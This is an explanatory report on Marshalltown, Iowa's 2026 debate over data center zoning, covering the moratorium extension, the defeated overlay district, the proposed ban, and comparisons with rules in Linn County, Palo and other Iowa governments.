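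The overlay and the smaller ordinances stayed on the original schedule and reached their third readings on November 23. The 40-acre limit had changed what developers could do in the overlay, but it probably didn't affect the overlay's schedule because the limit was in the main ordinance and the overlay ordinance mostly drew the map. If the council had adopted the overlay that night, the city would have had a map of special data center areas before it had finished the standards for them.

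The main ordinance would not be law when the moratorium ran out, whichever way the council counted the readings. From November 24, a developer could have applied under the old code unless the council extended the moratorium. On November 9, the council postponed its decision on an extension to November 23, the moratorium's last day.

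## The November 23 meeting and the extended moratorium

On November 23, the council first extended the expiring moratorium with no dissenting votes. Later in the meeting, which ran nearly four and a half hours, it voted 4-3 to proceed with a new ordinance banning data centers within the city limits, according to the Times Republican's *Marshalltown city council extends data center moratorium* (2026). It also advanced the zoning ordinance that would allow data centers on some industrial land. The table lists yes votes first.

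| Motion | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the moratorium to January 22, 2027 | Passed unanimously |
| Cap the floor space of data centers | Failed, tally unclear |
| Main ordinance (second reading) | Passed, tally unclear |
| Several smaller ordinances (third reading) | Passed, tallies unclear |
| Overlay district (third reading) | Failed 3-4, roll call unclear |
| Proceed with an ordinance banning data centers | Passed 4-3, roll call unclear |

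### Sixty more days

Many residents, including Laura Fricke, spoke in favor of extending the moratorium. The Planning and Zoning Commission had discussed whether to recommend an extension on October 21. Greg Nichols and Jeff Schneider, who had voted against a moratorium in July, voted to extend it.

Their reasons are unclear, but the choice had changed since July, because letting the moratorium lapse would now have put the old code back into effect before the new rules were ready. Councilors who wanted to allow data centers under the new rules had as much reason to avoid that as those who wanted no data centers.

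January 22 is 60 days after November 23, so the council used the only extension by resolution that the August ordinance allowed. In Iowa, a resolution takes effect when the mayor signs it, so the moratorium continued without a gap if Mayor Mike Ladehoff signed this one that night.

It is unclear when he signed, but a delay of a day or two would have made little difference. Under the Iowa Supreme Court's April ruling on wind turbines, a developer would not have gained a right to the old rules just by applying during that delay.

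The council cannot use the same shortcut again, so to extend the moratorium past January 22, it would have to pass a new ordinance, with a public hearing and three readings.

### Fonseca's limit on floor space

Before the second reading of the main ordinance, Councilor Melisa Fonseca proposed limiting the floor space used for data center operations to 75,000 square feet per building and, across all buildings, to 10 percent of the development's land area.

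Fonseca compared the first limit with the sizes of stores that residents knew: the Hy-Vee supermarket (71,822 square feet), the farm and home store Theisen's (87,500) and Walmart (214,000). She also pointed out that neither Ward 2 nor Ward 3 had any land in the proposed overlay. The Times Republican reported that she aimed to restrict the size of data centers and "keep the land more land than building."

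Swarm Systems' proposed data center would have exceeded both limits. Its single building of 125,000 square feet was two-thirds larger than the cap. The building would also have covered about 13.7 percent of the 21-acre site (914,760 square feet), where Fonseca's second limit would have allowed at most about 91,500 square feet. If the building were 150,000 square feet, as Mike Schlesinger wrote in the Times-Republican, it would have covered 16.4 percent of the site.

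Splitting the project into two buildings of 62,500 square feet would have solved the first problem, but solving the second would have required about 28.7 acres. Swarm's first offer to the city, in July, was for 29.33 acres, so the two buildings would have complied on that site. The amendment might have excluded offices or other space from "data center operations," but 40 percent of Swarm's single building would have had to be excluded to bring it under 75,000 square feet.

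Comparing floor space with land area for other sites shows how the 10 percent limit would have worked in practice.

| Site | Floor space (square feet) | Land (acres) | Floor space as a share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm, as presented in August | 125,000 | 21 | 13.7% |
| Swarm's floor space on the land it first sought | 125,000 | 29.33 | 9.8% |
| Cologix, Cedar Falls | 12,000 | 4 | 6.9% |
| QTS, Cedar Rapids | 2.8 million | 616 | 10.4% |
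| Meta, Altoona | 3.7 million | 613 | 13.9% |
| Walmart, Marshalltown | 214,000 | 25 | 19.7% |

Swarm's share is almost the same as that of Meta's campus, which has about 30 times as much floor space. QTS could have met the 10 percent limit by adding 27 acres. The rule would have preserved open land on each site without limiting the size of the data center, and companies that could afford plenty of land would have found it easiest to meet.

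The cap on each building would not have stopped a large campus either, because a developer could put up several buildings. On 172 acres, the two limits together would have allowed ten buildings totaling 750,000 square feet. Neither limit addressed electricity use.

Sue Cahill suggested raising the limit to 100,000 square feet as a compromise. Fonseca preferred to keep her own text and explore an increase later. Cahill's limit would still have been too low for Swarm's building. A building that size, limited to 10 percent of its land, would have needed about 23 acres.

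Nichols objected that the city would be treating one industry unfairly, since JBS and Lennox have large buildings too. Four days later, Joe Carter, chief executive of the MARSHALLTOWN Company, similarly wrote in the Times Republican's *Ban is bad for business* (2026) that he was grateful nobody had proposed a size limit for his own industry. Schneider thought the amendment would waste land.

Schneider's objection is more persuasive. Zoning codes regularly set different rules for different uses, so the size of the JBS plant does not settle how large a data center should be. The city would need a reason connected to data centers, such as their noise or power demand, and floor space is a loose measure of both. Requiring ten square feet of land for each square foot of building would also use up industrial land quickly. Taken literally, Fonseca's stated aim was to have more land than building,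 which any limit below 50 percent would have achieved.

The council voted down Fonseca's amendment, which would have prohibited buildings over 75,000 square feet. Her threshold was close to the 60,000 square feet in the early drafts and the 80,000 that Commissioner Ben Harris-Medina had suggested for the overlay, but those would only have brought more scrutiny to large buildings. The prohibition may have made the amendment harder to support for councilors who wanted only more review.

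### The ordinances that advanced

The main ordinance then passed its second reading without Fonseca's limits, and the council gave final approval to several smaller accompanying ordinances. These probably included the October measures requiring data centers to use the public water system and restricting private wells. If the well ordinance kept its October terms, it will apply to homeowners even if the city bans data centers.

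### The overlay's defeat

The overlay covered about 680 acres in two areas, one in the Edgewood Industrial Park and one along 18th Avenue. Its final terms would have allowed single-story data centers on sites under 40 acres by right and required a special use permit for anything larger.

Gary Thompson objected to having "two standards" within the general industrial district, the Times Republican reported. If the overlay's boundary ran between two neighboring industrial lots, a data center on one would have needed only staff approval, while an identical one next door would have needed Board of Adjustment approval after a hearing.

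Any overlay creates two standards, so Thompson's objection depends on whether the land inside this one was different enough to justify an easier route. The case for the overlay was that the city had already chosen these areas as suitable, so a hearing on each small project could repeat a debate over location that the council had settled when it drew the map. Developers would also know the requirements in advance under the overlay.

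That case was stronger in Edgewood, an industrial park with a meatpacking plant nearby, than along 18th Avenue, where the owners of Diamond Roots LLC farmed next to the proposed district. The council could have kept the Edgewood area and dropped the 18th Avenue one, but it is unclear whether anyone proposed that.

John Hall of the Chamber and Jon Boston, the commission's chairman, addressed the council. The overlay then failed on its third reading. It had passed its first reading 4-3 in October, so at least one of its October supporters voted against it in November.

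Swarm's project was back in much the same position as before the commission proposed the overlay. If the main ordinance became law, the company could build in Edgewood only with a special use permit and after a public hearing, which residents had been about to lose.

### From a pause to a proposed ban

The council rejected a temporary moratorium on June 22 but agreed to one on July 13. By November, four of the seven councilors were willing to pursue a permanent prohibition. *Ban data centers* (2026), a letter published in the Times Republican a week before the meeting, argued that the city had failed to adopt "substantive regulations" and had rejected residents' suggestions. It is unclear which reasons persuaded the four councilors. Their vote to proceed with an ordinance does not commit them to passing it.

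Carter argued that the ban was unnecessary because the proposed rules already covered many of the concerns speakers had raised. He accused supporters of changing their demand from "a pause to get those rules right" to a ban. He also thought companies in other industries would take a ban as a warning that Marshalltown might reject their projects before considering their merits.

The accusation of moving the goalposts is fair against anyone who supported the moratorium only to allow time to write rules. Thompson had said in July that once the council agreed on standards, he would have no grounds to vote against a project that met them. The accusation does not apply to Marco Yepez-Gomez, who had suggested considering a ban on larger data centers when he first asked for a pause. Residents who considered the finished rules too weak could also say that the city had not achieved the purpose of the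 pause.

Carter cited Swarm's project as an example of what the city would lose: two years of work for 300 to 400 construction workers, the 50 to 60 permanent jobs and about $3 million a year in property tax. The tax figure is Swarm's own estimate. Schneider's rule of thumb gives a much lower sum, but a ban would give up that new revenue too.

Schlesinger compared residents to Lucy in the *Peanuts* comic strip, who pulls the football away each time Charlie Brown runs up to kick it. He wrote that opponents raised water, then electricity costs and then noise, finding a new objection whenever the city answered the last one. He also wrote that the closed-loop requirement would limit a data center's water use to roughly that of an average restaurant. Swarm's estimate of its own water use might support that comparison, but the requirement would not, because Clayton Ender mentioned no limit on the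 supplemental adiabatic cooling it allows.

*Don't ban a viable progressive industry*, a December 1 letter by Boyd (2026), was mainly about public opinion. Boyd wrote that Thompson had reported 90 percent opposition to data centers among the people he heard from. Boyd did not dispute the number but argued that councilors also have to do what is best for the community, citing the 18th-century politician Edmund Burke's view that representatives owe voters their judgment. Carter thought many residents had no strong feelings either way and were reluctant to speak in a room that had become "emotional and confrontational."

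Thompson's figure is good evidence that the people who contacted him opposed data centers, but they were not a random sample of the city. Carter gave no count of the quieter residents he described. Neither man's impression can replace a survey, and the national poll that Yepez-Gomez cited in July did not cover Marshalltown's ordinance.

A ban would also need to define "data center." Ender had told residents in August that an enterprise data center may be only a server room, so a broad ban could stop a hospital or factory from expanding its own computing, while a narrow one might still allow projects like Swarm's. The council could stop Swarm more simply by refusing to sell the land. The ban would matter more on private land inside the city, and it would not apply to Shady Oaks Road unless the city annexed that area.

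### What has to happen by January 22

The council usually meets on the second and fourth Mondays, so the main ordinance would have its third reading on December 14. It was not yet law as of early December, and Boyd treated the ban as undecided in the letter.

The council has less time to pass the ban. Like the other zoning changes, the ban would need a public hearing and three readings, and the commission would ordinarily review it first. If the council held the first reading on December 14, it could hold the third on January 11. If it waited until December 28 for the first reading, the third would fall on January 25, three days after the moratorium ends. The council could hold special meetings to finish sooner. Waiving a reading would take six votes, and only four councilors voted to proceed with the ban.

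What a developer could do after January 22 depends on which ordinance is in force by then.

| In force on January 23 | Where a data center could seek approval | How the city would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ordinance | Any zoning district | Special use permit under the old code |
| Main ordinance only | General industrial land | Special use permit under the new standards |
| Ban | Nowhere in the city, if the ban covers all data centers | No approval available |

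Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to pass the main ordinance too. If they defeated it and then did not pass the ban in time, the old code would apply again, and it restricts data centers less than either ordinance would.

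## Residents' charges checked against the ordinance

In July, Maggie Valentine told the council that a four-month pause was a "conservative, common sense thing to do," according to the Times Republican. In August, she told Amir Atefi that Swarm's plan sounded promising if he could prove it. On November 16, a week before the moratorium was due to expire, the paper published her letter urging residents to demand a ban.

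The main ordinance was then awaiting its second reading, and the package still included the overlay district. The table compares her charges with the ordinance's text, using Clayton Ender's October 26 summary and the 40-acre limit that followed in November.

| Charge | Finding | Mid-November text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers influenced the ordinance | Accurate for one clause | Supplemental adiabatic cooling, at Atefi's request |
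| On-site power generation by special use permit | Plausible but unconfirmed | Exact wording unclear |
| Evaporative cooling | Accurate, with an omission | Only as a supplement to a closed loop |
| Building next to homes | Partly accurate | Distance rule for noisy equipment, but apparently no ban on adjoining lots |
| Loss of public hearings | Partly accurate | No hearing for one-story projects under 40 acres in the overlay |
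| No cap on water or power | Accurate | No limit in gallons or megawatts |
| Inadequate setbacks | A matter of judgment | 600 feet for noisy equipment, or as little as 300 with a noise study |
| No limit on building size | Accurate | Size affected only the approval process |
| Easier to build than before | Partly accurate | Easier approval for some projects, under stricter standards |
| Officials "conspired" with developers and Alliant | Unproved | Not applicable |

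### Cooling and water

Valentine was right that the ordinance allowed evaporative cooling, but she left out a restriction. The Times Republican reported that a closed loop had to be the main system and that adiabatic cooling could only supplement it. The old code had no rule on cooling, so a developer could have asked the Board of Adjustment to approve evaporation as the main system. The new rule was stricter, even with the concession Atefi had obtained.

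The ordinance also set no cap on water use, which left the amount to Marshalltown Water Works.

Mayor Mike Ladehoff told residents in July that data centers had "gotten better" in their use of water and electricity, and he rejected the idea that the city would run out of either. At the same meeting, John Hall of the Chamber, whose staff handled the inquiries and who was therefore well placed to know, said that heavy water users were not approaching Marshalltown. But Ender told the council in October that the rules would govern all future development, including companies that had not yet inquired. If Hall was right, a cap would have had little effect on his current prospects.

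### Electricity and on-site generation

The ordinance did not limit power use either. Councilor Marco Yepez-Gomez had complained in July that the city's handout on best practices had no such limit. Councilor Greg Nichols answered that he cared more about keeping the costs off other customers. "But if they've got the capacity, I don't see the risk," he said, according to the Times Republican. Ender told the council in June that a ban above a certain number of megawatts would probably need review by the city's lawyers, the Times Republican reported.

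Valentine's letter is the only account of the clause on power generation. She wrote that the ordinance "grants data centers onsite power generation thru special use permit," and did not mention any limit on the type or size of plant. Such a clause would fit what the commissioners discussed in September, when they wanted data centers to connect to the grid and run backup generators only in emergencies. A special use permit could have allowed exceptions.

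Even if she described the clause correctly, it gave developers little new privilege. The old code classified power plants as major utilities, which were eligible for a special use permit in every district under the use table in the City of Marshalltown's *Zoning Ordinance* (2022). A developer might also have argued that a plant serving only its own data center was an accessory use, which the old code allowed alongside a permitted main use. Requiring a permit would have ruled out that argument and given residents a hearing on the plant.

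### Distance from homes

The 600-foot distance applied to generators and outdoor cooling equipment, and the ordinance set two types of buffer yard. Neither requirement appears to have prevented a data center's lot from bordering a residential one, so Valentine's word "adjacent" was fair. An October draft had allowed the building within 30 feet of a residential property line, and it is unclear whether the commission changed that figure after Ben Harris-Medina objected.

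The old code, however, let a developer seek a permit for a data center in a residential district, while the new text limited data centers to general industrial land and the overlay.

For a project of Swarm's size, 600 feet is a substantial distance. The company's last known offer was for 21.77 acres. If that site were square, it would be about 974 feet deep, and if homes lined one edge, the equipment would have to go in the farthest 374 feet. With a favorable noise study, that strip would grow to 674 feet.

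Whether the distance is "adequate" depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The data center rule measured from the equipment, so a developer could put the cooling units on the far side of a site and a large building near the homes. This method addresses noise better than truck traffic, lighting or the view of a long wall. Marshalltown already required adult entertainment businesses to be at least 750 feet from residential areas, measured between property lines. The two rules have different purposes, but the older one shows that the city could have kept the whole data center site away from homes.

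### Building size

Valentine was right that the ordinance did not cap building size. The 40-acre and one-story limits determined only whether a project in the overlay needed a special use permit. A week after her letter, the council voted down Councilor Melisa Fonseca's proposed cap of 75,000 square feet per building.

Nichols argued that a size cap would treat one industry unfairly. The old code already capped the size of one type of business, limiting micro-manufacturing in general commercial districts to 5,000 square feet. That cap did not apply in the general industrial district, where the city's big factories belong, so Nichols could still argue that a cap there would be unusual.

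### Public hearings

The old code required a public hearing on every data center. The mid-November text dropped that requirement only for one-story projects on less than 40 acres inside the overlay, the Times Republican reported. Valentine was therefore right only about smaller projects on the overlay's 680 acres.

If a project had been approved by right, residents would have lost the chance to speak at a hearing, and the board could not have attached conditions. The project would also have avoided the old code's test of whether water and electricity supplies were adequate, which applied to special uses, unless the new ordinance repeated it.

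Supporters could answer that the code already allowed warehouses and light industry by right on general industrial land. In June, Hall had said that data centers usually look like large warehouses. His comparison is a good argument for regulating their appearance the same way, but it is less persuasive on electricity or cooling noise, the main reasons residents wanted separate rules.

### Other rules that the city left out

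Valentine also accused the city of failing to adopt "substantive regulations" and rejecting residents' suggestions. The main ordinance was not yet law, but her description of it is too sweeping. The pending text would require closed-loop cooling and limit data centers to industrial land and the overlay. It also doubled an earlier draft's required distance between noisy equipment and homes.

The ordinance can also be judged against the council's own instructions from July, when Fonseca had moved to request standards on setbacks, buffers, noise, generators, air quality, stormwater, emergency access and infrastructure capacity, along with criteria for development agreements. By November, the ordinance covered several of these subjects. The infrastructure triggers had been dropped along with the Master Development Plan, and neither Ender's summary nor the reports of the November votes mention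 criteria for development agreements.

Jon Boston, the commission's chairman, had defended the lack of an emergency clause by saying that the drafters tried not to repeat other codes, according to the Times Republican. That reason does not explain the lack of caps on water and power, since they would not have repeated anything in the zoning code.

It also doesn't explain why the commission appears to have dropped the decommissioning plan. Marshalltown already required utility-scale solar developers to submit one stating what would trigger a closure, who was responsible, how long removal would take and how the land would be restored. The commission could have adapted those terms for data centers with little drafting. In August, Leigh Bauder asked Atefi about Swarm's long-term plans for the site, including decommissioning, but Maharry reports only Atefi's answer about investors.

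### One project under four sets of rules

Valentine's broadest claim was that the city had "made it easier for data centers to build in Marshalltown" than it was before residents demanded regulations. Swarm's proposal is a useful test of this claim because its details are public. The table assumes that Swarm's lot in the Edgewood Industrial Park was zoned general industrial and lay inside the proposed overlay.

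| Rules | Who would decide | Public hearing | Main standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | Board of Adjustment, after a commission recommendation | Yes | General special use standards, ordinary setbacks and the 50-decibel night limit |
| September draft | Commission for the Master Development Plan, and Board of Adjustment for any special use permit | Yes | C-weighted noise limits, water-conserving cooling, review at full buildout and a funded decommissioning plan |
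| Mid-November text with the overlay | City staff | No | Closed-loop main cooling, equipment distances, buffer yards and public water |
| Text after November 23, if it becomes law | Board of Adjustment, after a commission recommendation | Yes | The mid-November standards plus the general special use standards |

Under the September draft, Swarm's building would have needed the Master Development Plan because of its size, although its estimated water use of 1,400 gallons a day was less than 2 percent of the separate water threshold. Even if Atefi's presentation had persuaded everyone that Swarm would use little water, the project would still have faced the wider review.

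The overlay would have given Swarm an easier approval process than the old code. Swarm would have faced stricter technical standards, but Atefi was already planning a closed loop and had asked for the clause on supplemental cooling. The distance and buffer rules might have forced him to rearrange the site, but replacing a hearing before an appointed board with a staff check would probably have helped him more than those rules hurt him. Valentine's claim was accurate for this project on the day the newspaper published her letter.

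The claim was not accurate for every project. On farmland near Shady Oaks Road, a developer already needed annexation and a permit, and the November text added a council vote on zoning.

The council's vote against the overlay on November 23 reversed the rules' effect on Swarm. If the main ordinance becomes law, the company will need the old permit and also have to meet the new standards, so building in Marshalltown would be harder for it than it was in June.

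The permit also lets the city hold Atefi to what he said, because the Board of Adjustment could turn a promise about noise or landscaping into a binding condition. City staff checking a project against written standards could not do that. But the City of Marshalltown let the board add conditions to reduce harm to "surrounding properties in the zoning district of the property" seeking the permit. Read literally, that covers Swarm's industrial neighbors and leaves out homes in other districts. The board could still refuse a project that was incompatible with adjacent homes, but a developer might challenge a condition written to protect those homes.

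None of the four versions gave the elected council a vote on the permit. Yepez-Gomez said in July that he aimed to ensure the council had a say. In August Ladehoff assured a speaker that the city did not want a "bad" project and added, "That's why you elected these people to represent you," the Times-Republican reported. The council's power over Swarm came instead from the city's ownership of the lot.

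### Influence and the charge of conspiracy

Valentine's most serious accusation was that city employees and elected officials had "conspired with data center developers and Alliant Energy representatives" to get around residents' expectation of independent rules. Conspiracy implies a secret agreement, which is much harder to prove than influence.

There is good evidence of influence. According to Layne Pieri's column in the Times Republican, Ender acknowledged adding the adiabatic clause at Atefi's request. The council had also given the Chamber a role from the start, voting 5-2 on July 13 to have staff prepare the zoning amendments with the city attorney and the Chamber's economic development team, whose job includes recruiting companies. Valentine could reasonably object to that arrangement, but the councilors approved it in a public vote.

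Other contacts took place out of public view. Some city employees signed nondisclosure agreements with a prospect, and the city kept Swarm's July bid for land confidential. Hall and Atefi invited councilors to private meetings, and Nichols and Jeff Schneider accepted. Matthew Brodin cited unspecified "behind-the-scenes issues" when he resigned from the commission in August. Residents had grounds for suspicion, including the late disclosure of Atefi's request.

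Several facts do not fit easily with a coordinated plan to help Swarm. Nichols and Schneider opposed the moratorium in June, well before those invitations, so the meetings cannot explain their position. On August 24 they were the only councilors who voted to discuss the land deal in open session. According to Maharry, the city had answered Swarm's offer by insisting on a date after the moratorium, which Atefi did not accept.

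The case against Alliant is weaker still. Kiley Miller of Alliant argued the company's position at a public council meeting in June and at a public work session in August, which the Times-Republican covered. Alliant had an obvious interest in attracting large customers, but there is no evidence that it asked for a particular clause. The provision on power generation would have worked against that interest if it let data centers supply their own electricity.

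Ender answered the broader complaint by pointing to the hearings, roundtable and open house. In August he had said he would welcome help from academics, business professionals and citizens, the Times-Republican reported. Residents had chances to take part, but that does not show that their comments carried as much weight as Atefi's, and Ender had acknowledged that a developer got the wording he wanted in one clause.

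Messages between Atefi, Hall and city staff during the drafting would be the best evidence of whether there was anything more. If the state upholds Yepez-Gomez's complaint about the July 27 closed session, that will mean councilors broke the open meetings law, but it won't show that they had an agreement with Swarm or Alliant about the zoning rules.

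## What Marshall County and other Iowa governments did

Marshall County's three supervisors voted unanimously on September 23, 2026, to stop taking data center applications for six months. Residents had been asking for a moratorium since July, when they raised it at a meeting with no data center item on its agenda, according to the Times Republican's *Public commenters urge supervisors to enact data center moratorium* (2026). If the six months began on the day of the vote, the county's pause will end around March 23, 2027, two months after Marshalltown's.

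The county's zoning commission had recommended an ordinance. The Times Republican's *Supervisors OK six-month data center moratorium resolution* (2026) reported that the supervisors used a single resolution instead. Marshalltown's lawyers had advised in July that only an ordinance would be enforceable, and it is unclear whether the county's attorney considered this objection. Linn and Woodbury counties also used resolutions for their pauses.

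At a meeting in August, Marshall County's zoning administrator, Tyler Kelley, said no developer had contacted the county about land outside any city. At the same meeting, Maharry reported, John Hall of the Chamber said there were potential projects outside Marshalltown's limits but they would seek annexation if they went ahead.

### What annexation would change

A county's zoning rules apply only to unincorporated land. If Marshalltown annexed land along Shady Oaks Road, the city's rules would replace the county's there, including the supervisors' moratorium. Marshalltown's own moratorium does not prevent annexation. A developer could ask the city to annex land now and apply after January 22 under whatever rules the city has by then.

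Clayton Ender told the county commission that the city prefers fully voluntary annexations, in which every landowner consents, and that these need only the city's approval. An "80/20" annexation includes a minority of land whose owners object, which triggers a state review. The supervisors can pass a resolution for or against an annexation, but they cannot veto a fully voluntary one. Sheri Larsen, who lives on Shady Oaks Road, wanted them to have more say.

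If Marshalltown bans data centers, developers will have a reason to build outside the city, so the rules the county writes during its pause will matter more.

### Linn County's rules

Linn County, which includes Cedar Rapids, wrote its rules before it adopted a pause. In September 2025 Google approached the county about a 545-acre campus beside the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, near Palo. The plant closed in 2020, and Google is paying to restart it in return for more than 90 percent of its output.

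Linn County's ordinance classifies a data center as large-scale if it has more than 20 megawatts of electrical capacity or uses more than 50 gallons of water a minute for cooling, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center zoning ordinance heading to Linn County supervisors*. Fifty gallons a minute is 72,000 gallons a day, close to the 75,000-gallon threshold in Marshalltown's early drafts.

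A large-scale project needs rezoning to a special district, so the elected supervisors decide whether to allow it. The developer must first submit a study showing that the project would have enough water without unduly harming other users. Before getting a building permit, the developer must sign a water-use agreement with the county that covers monitoring and reporting and can include cutbacks during a drought. The table compares the January draft in Linn County's *Chapter 107 Unified Development Code (UDC) Text Amendments* (2026) with the ordinance pending in Marshalltown.

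| Subject | Linn County, January draft | Marshalltown, pending ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Elected supervisors | Appointed Board of Adjustment |
| Water | Study and water-use agreement | Public water system required |
| Cooling | Developer describes the technology | Closed loop as the main system |
| Distance from homes | 1,000 feet from the nearest building to residentially zoned land | 600 feet for noisy equipment, or as little as 300 with a noise study |
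| Low-frequency noise | 65 C-weighted decibels at neighboring homes | No C-weighted figures |
| Emergencies | Response plan written with local first responders | Left to the fire code |
| Community benefits | Fund created through an economic development agreement | Apparently none |

Several protections that Marshalltown rejected or dropped appear in another Iowa government's rules. Linn County also found a way to require an agreement with the developer, which Marshalltown's lawyers had considered legally risky. It attached the agreement to a rezoning, which the county supervisors are free to refuse. Marshalltown could have tried the same approach by allowing data centers only in a new zoning district.

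Even Linn County did not cap water use. Its planning director, Charlie Nichols, said the Iowa Department of Natural Resources or the local water utility has final authority over how much water a business can use. Pam Mackey Taylor of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told the county's planning commission that the draft had very few requirements on water, electricity or air pollution from diesel generators. Marshalltown's rule on closed-loop cooling is stricter than anything in the Linn draft.

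The draft's thresholds would also exempt smaller data centers from the water study, emergency plan and economic agreement, though they would still have to meet the setback and noise rules. Swarm Systems expected its Marshalltown project to use less than one gallon of water a minute, so the project would have needed the water study only if it drew more than 20 megawatts.

### Google's turn to Palo

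Google helped draft the ordinance, then asked Palo, a town of about 1,600 people, to annex the site. Iowa Public Radio's *How Google's plan to build a data center created a rift* (2026) reconstructs much of this sequence from public records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Nichols asks Google to respond to the draft's water language |
| January 12, 2026 | Google suggests changes; a lawyer reportedly representing it emails a Palo council member |
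| Mid-January | Google makes its final financial offer to the county |
| January 27 | The county asks for more money |
| January 28 | Google discusses annexation with Palo officials |
| February | The supervisors adopt the ordinance unanimously |
| February 26 | The county says it will accept Google's offer; Google says it is pursuing annexation |

The supervisors said Google had moved to avoid their rules, and the records partly support them. Nichols rejected the company's suggested changes to the sections on water and the economic agreement. He told Inside Climate News that Google had objected to publicly disclosing its water use and to paying full property taxes (*Google’s Response to an Iowa County’s New Data Center Requirements?*).

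But Google's contacts with Palo began before the ordinance passed, so the final vote cannot have prompted them. The company had already seen the draft and may have been responding to rules it expected. Palo's mayor, Bryan Busch, says nobody discussed annexation with the town before late January. The subject line of the January 12 email mentions only an introduction, so it does not settle whether he is right.

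Money is another possible reason. Google had offered annual community payments of $1 million per building, rising 2 percent a year. The county asked for $3.25 million per building, rising 4 percent a year, or $70 million per building upfront. For six buildings, the county's annual option would have brought in $19.5 million in the first year, compared with $6 million under Google's offer.

But the county had dropped that demand by February 26, and Google still left. According to one document, the company would pay over $3.2 million a year in property taxes per building in Palo and about $2.5 million in the unincorporated county. Google's own $1 million offer would bring the county figure to about $3.5 million, slightly more than in Palo, and any community payments to Palo would narrow or reverse that difference. The water terms are therefore a more likely reason for the final decision, though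 a month of talks with Palo may also have given Google confidence that it would get a better deal there.

Google has not publicly explained its choice beyond general statements about its investment and the region's economy. Supervisor Sami Scheetz suspected that the company wanted less water regulation and lower payments, but called this a guess. Scheetz confirmed that nothing in the ordinance prevented Google from applying, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Google to shift data center plans from rural Linn County to Palo*.

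The case is therefore good evidence that strict rules can lead a developer to look for another local government. But Google kept the same site, so the case is weak evidence for the fear in Marshalltown that strict rules drive investment out of an area. Google's agreement with the nuclear plant gave it a strong reason to stay, and the companies considering Marshalltown may have no similar reason.

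The land Swarm wanted was already inside Marshalltown, so it could not have copied Google's move without changing sites. A developer near Shady Oaks Road could choose between city and county rules. Google's choice also affected who received the taxes. According to the records, Linn County would get about $610,000 a year per building after annexation instead of $872,000, while Palo would gain more than $1 million.

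### Palo's ordinance and Linn County's pause

Palo had no data center rules when Google approached it. Its council passed an ordinance 4-1 on July 20, covering setbacks, noise, traffic and the information a developer must submit. The Corridor Business Journal's *Palo approves final reading of data center ordinance* reports that the ordinance leaves water regulation to the state and other authorities. Busch told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that Palo could add a water study to a development agreement once it had an application.

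Palo can bargain for such an agreement because Google needs the council to approve both the annexation and a rezoning. But residents will not know the terms in advance, whereas they would if the ordinance contained the requirement. Some of their complaints resembled those in Marshalltown. One resident asked for a six-month moratorium, and another said the council had not changed the ordinance at all between meetings.

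Council members answered that Palo would have less influence over the project if it stayed under county rules. At the July 13 meeting, officials compared this with Fairfax's lack of say over the Cedar Rapids data centers, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Divided Palo council approves second reading of data center ordinance*.

On July 1, Linn County's supervisors voted 2-1 to suspend the main part of their own ordinance by not accepting applications to rezone land for large data centers until January 1, 2028. Supervisor Brandy Meisheid, who proposed the pause, had supported Google's project at first but became concerned about the combined effect of all the data centers planned in the county. An engineering firm had estimated that a regional water report would take about 17 months.

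Scheetz voted no, arguing that the county was declaring its ordinance inadequate before any developer had applied under it. He also argued that the pause would send projects to places with weaker rules, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026). Google's departure illustrates his concern, but the company had left four months before the pause.

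Scheetz's first point also makes Linn County's ordinance a limited example for Marshalltown. The county showed that a local government can enact these protections, but nobody will know how well they work or whether they would survive a legal challenge until a developer applies or a court reviews the ordinance.

Later in July, the county opened talks about an exception for Google, Billingham reported in *Linn County considers exception for Google* (2026). It is unclear whether the supervisors granted one. Google continued with its proposed data center in Palo. At a public meeting on October 22, the company said it hoped to break ground in early 2027 on six buildings that would use 10 million to 14 million gallons of water a day, according to KCRR's *Google Answers Residents' Questions About Proposed Palo Data Center* (2026). The water would come from the Cedar River. Marshalltown Water Works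 could not supply such a project even with its new treatment plant.

Google also agreed in October to pay for a regional water study led by Linn County (Billingham, 2026, *Google gives Palo details and water study on data center*). Its January offer to the county had included $500,000 for such a study, but the county lost that money when Google turned to Palo. The reversal suggests that Google did not object to studying the water supply. It probably found continuing disclosure and possible cutbacks harder to accept, and *Data centers’ new tool* (Skibell and Wittenberg, 2026) describes those parts of the water-use agreement as a major sticking point.

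At the end of October, Google still needed the Palo council's approval. It is unclear whether Google has since applied for annexation. Linn County's moratorium runs through all of 2027 unless the supervisors shorten it.

### Woodbury County, Salix and Council Bluffs

Woodbury County, in northwest Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium on June 23. According to the county's *Twelve (12) month Moratorium on the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications*, its zoning code had no category for modern data centers, and the supervisors did not want to approve projects under outdated rules while they wrote new ones. *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* (Brummer, 2026) reported that the town of Salix had annexed farmland for a possible data center before the vote. Because the moratorium covers only unincorporated land, it could not stop that project.

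Google remained interested in Salix and on August 3 announced an agreement with the utility MidAmerican Energy for a possible data center there (Perez, 2026, *Google finalizes agreement with MidAmerican Energy for possible data center in Salix*). On August 20 the Salix council voted 3-2 against a one-year pause of its own. Denise Burkhart, who opposed the pause, said Salix needed to talk to Google to learn whether the project would suit the town. Gene Monk wanted a year for research because he thought the decision was "too big" for five council members.

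The land in Salix still needed rezoning, and Woodbury County had challenged the annexation in court, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium* (2026). The county argued that Salix had not properly notified residents and had included land that did not border the town. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. The county's moratorium is due to last until June 2027.

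Council Bluffs, which already has a Google data center, also rejected a one-year pause. Councilman Doug Rew said a pause would tell developers that the city was not "open for business," the argument that opponents had made in Marshalltown. Mayor Jill Shudak had wanted time to update the rules and examine sewer capacity. Public Works Director Matt Cox said developers were asking for 1 million or 2 million gallons of water a day, and that one or two such projects would use up the city's capacity. It is unclear whether the council has since reconsidered.

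Several council members preferred to settle such problems in negotiations with each developer, much as Marshalltown's council had in June. Cox told Radio Iowa, in *Council Bluffs council rejects data center moratorium*, that this approach strained city staff and left developers unsure what to expect. His account suggests that companies don't always prefer a city without fixed rules.
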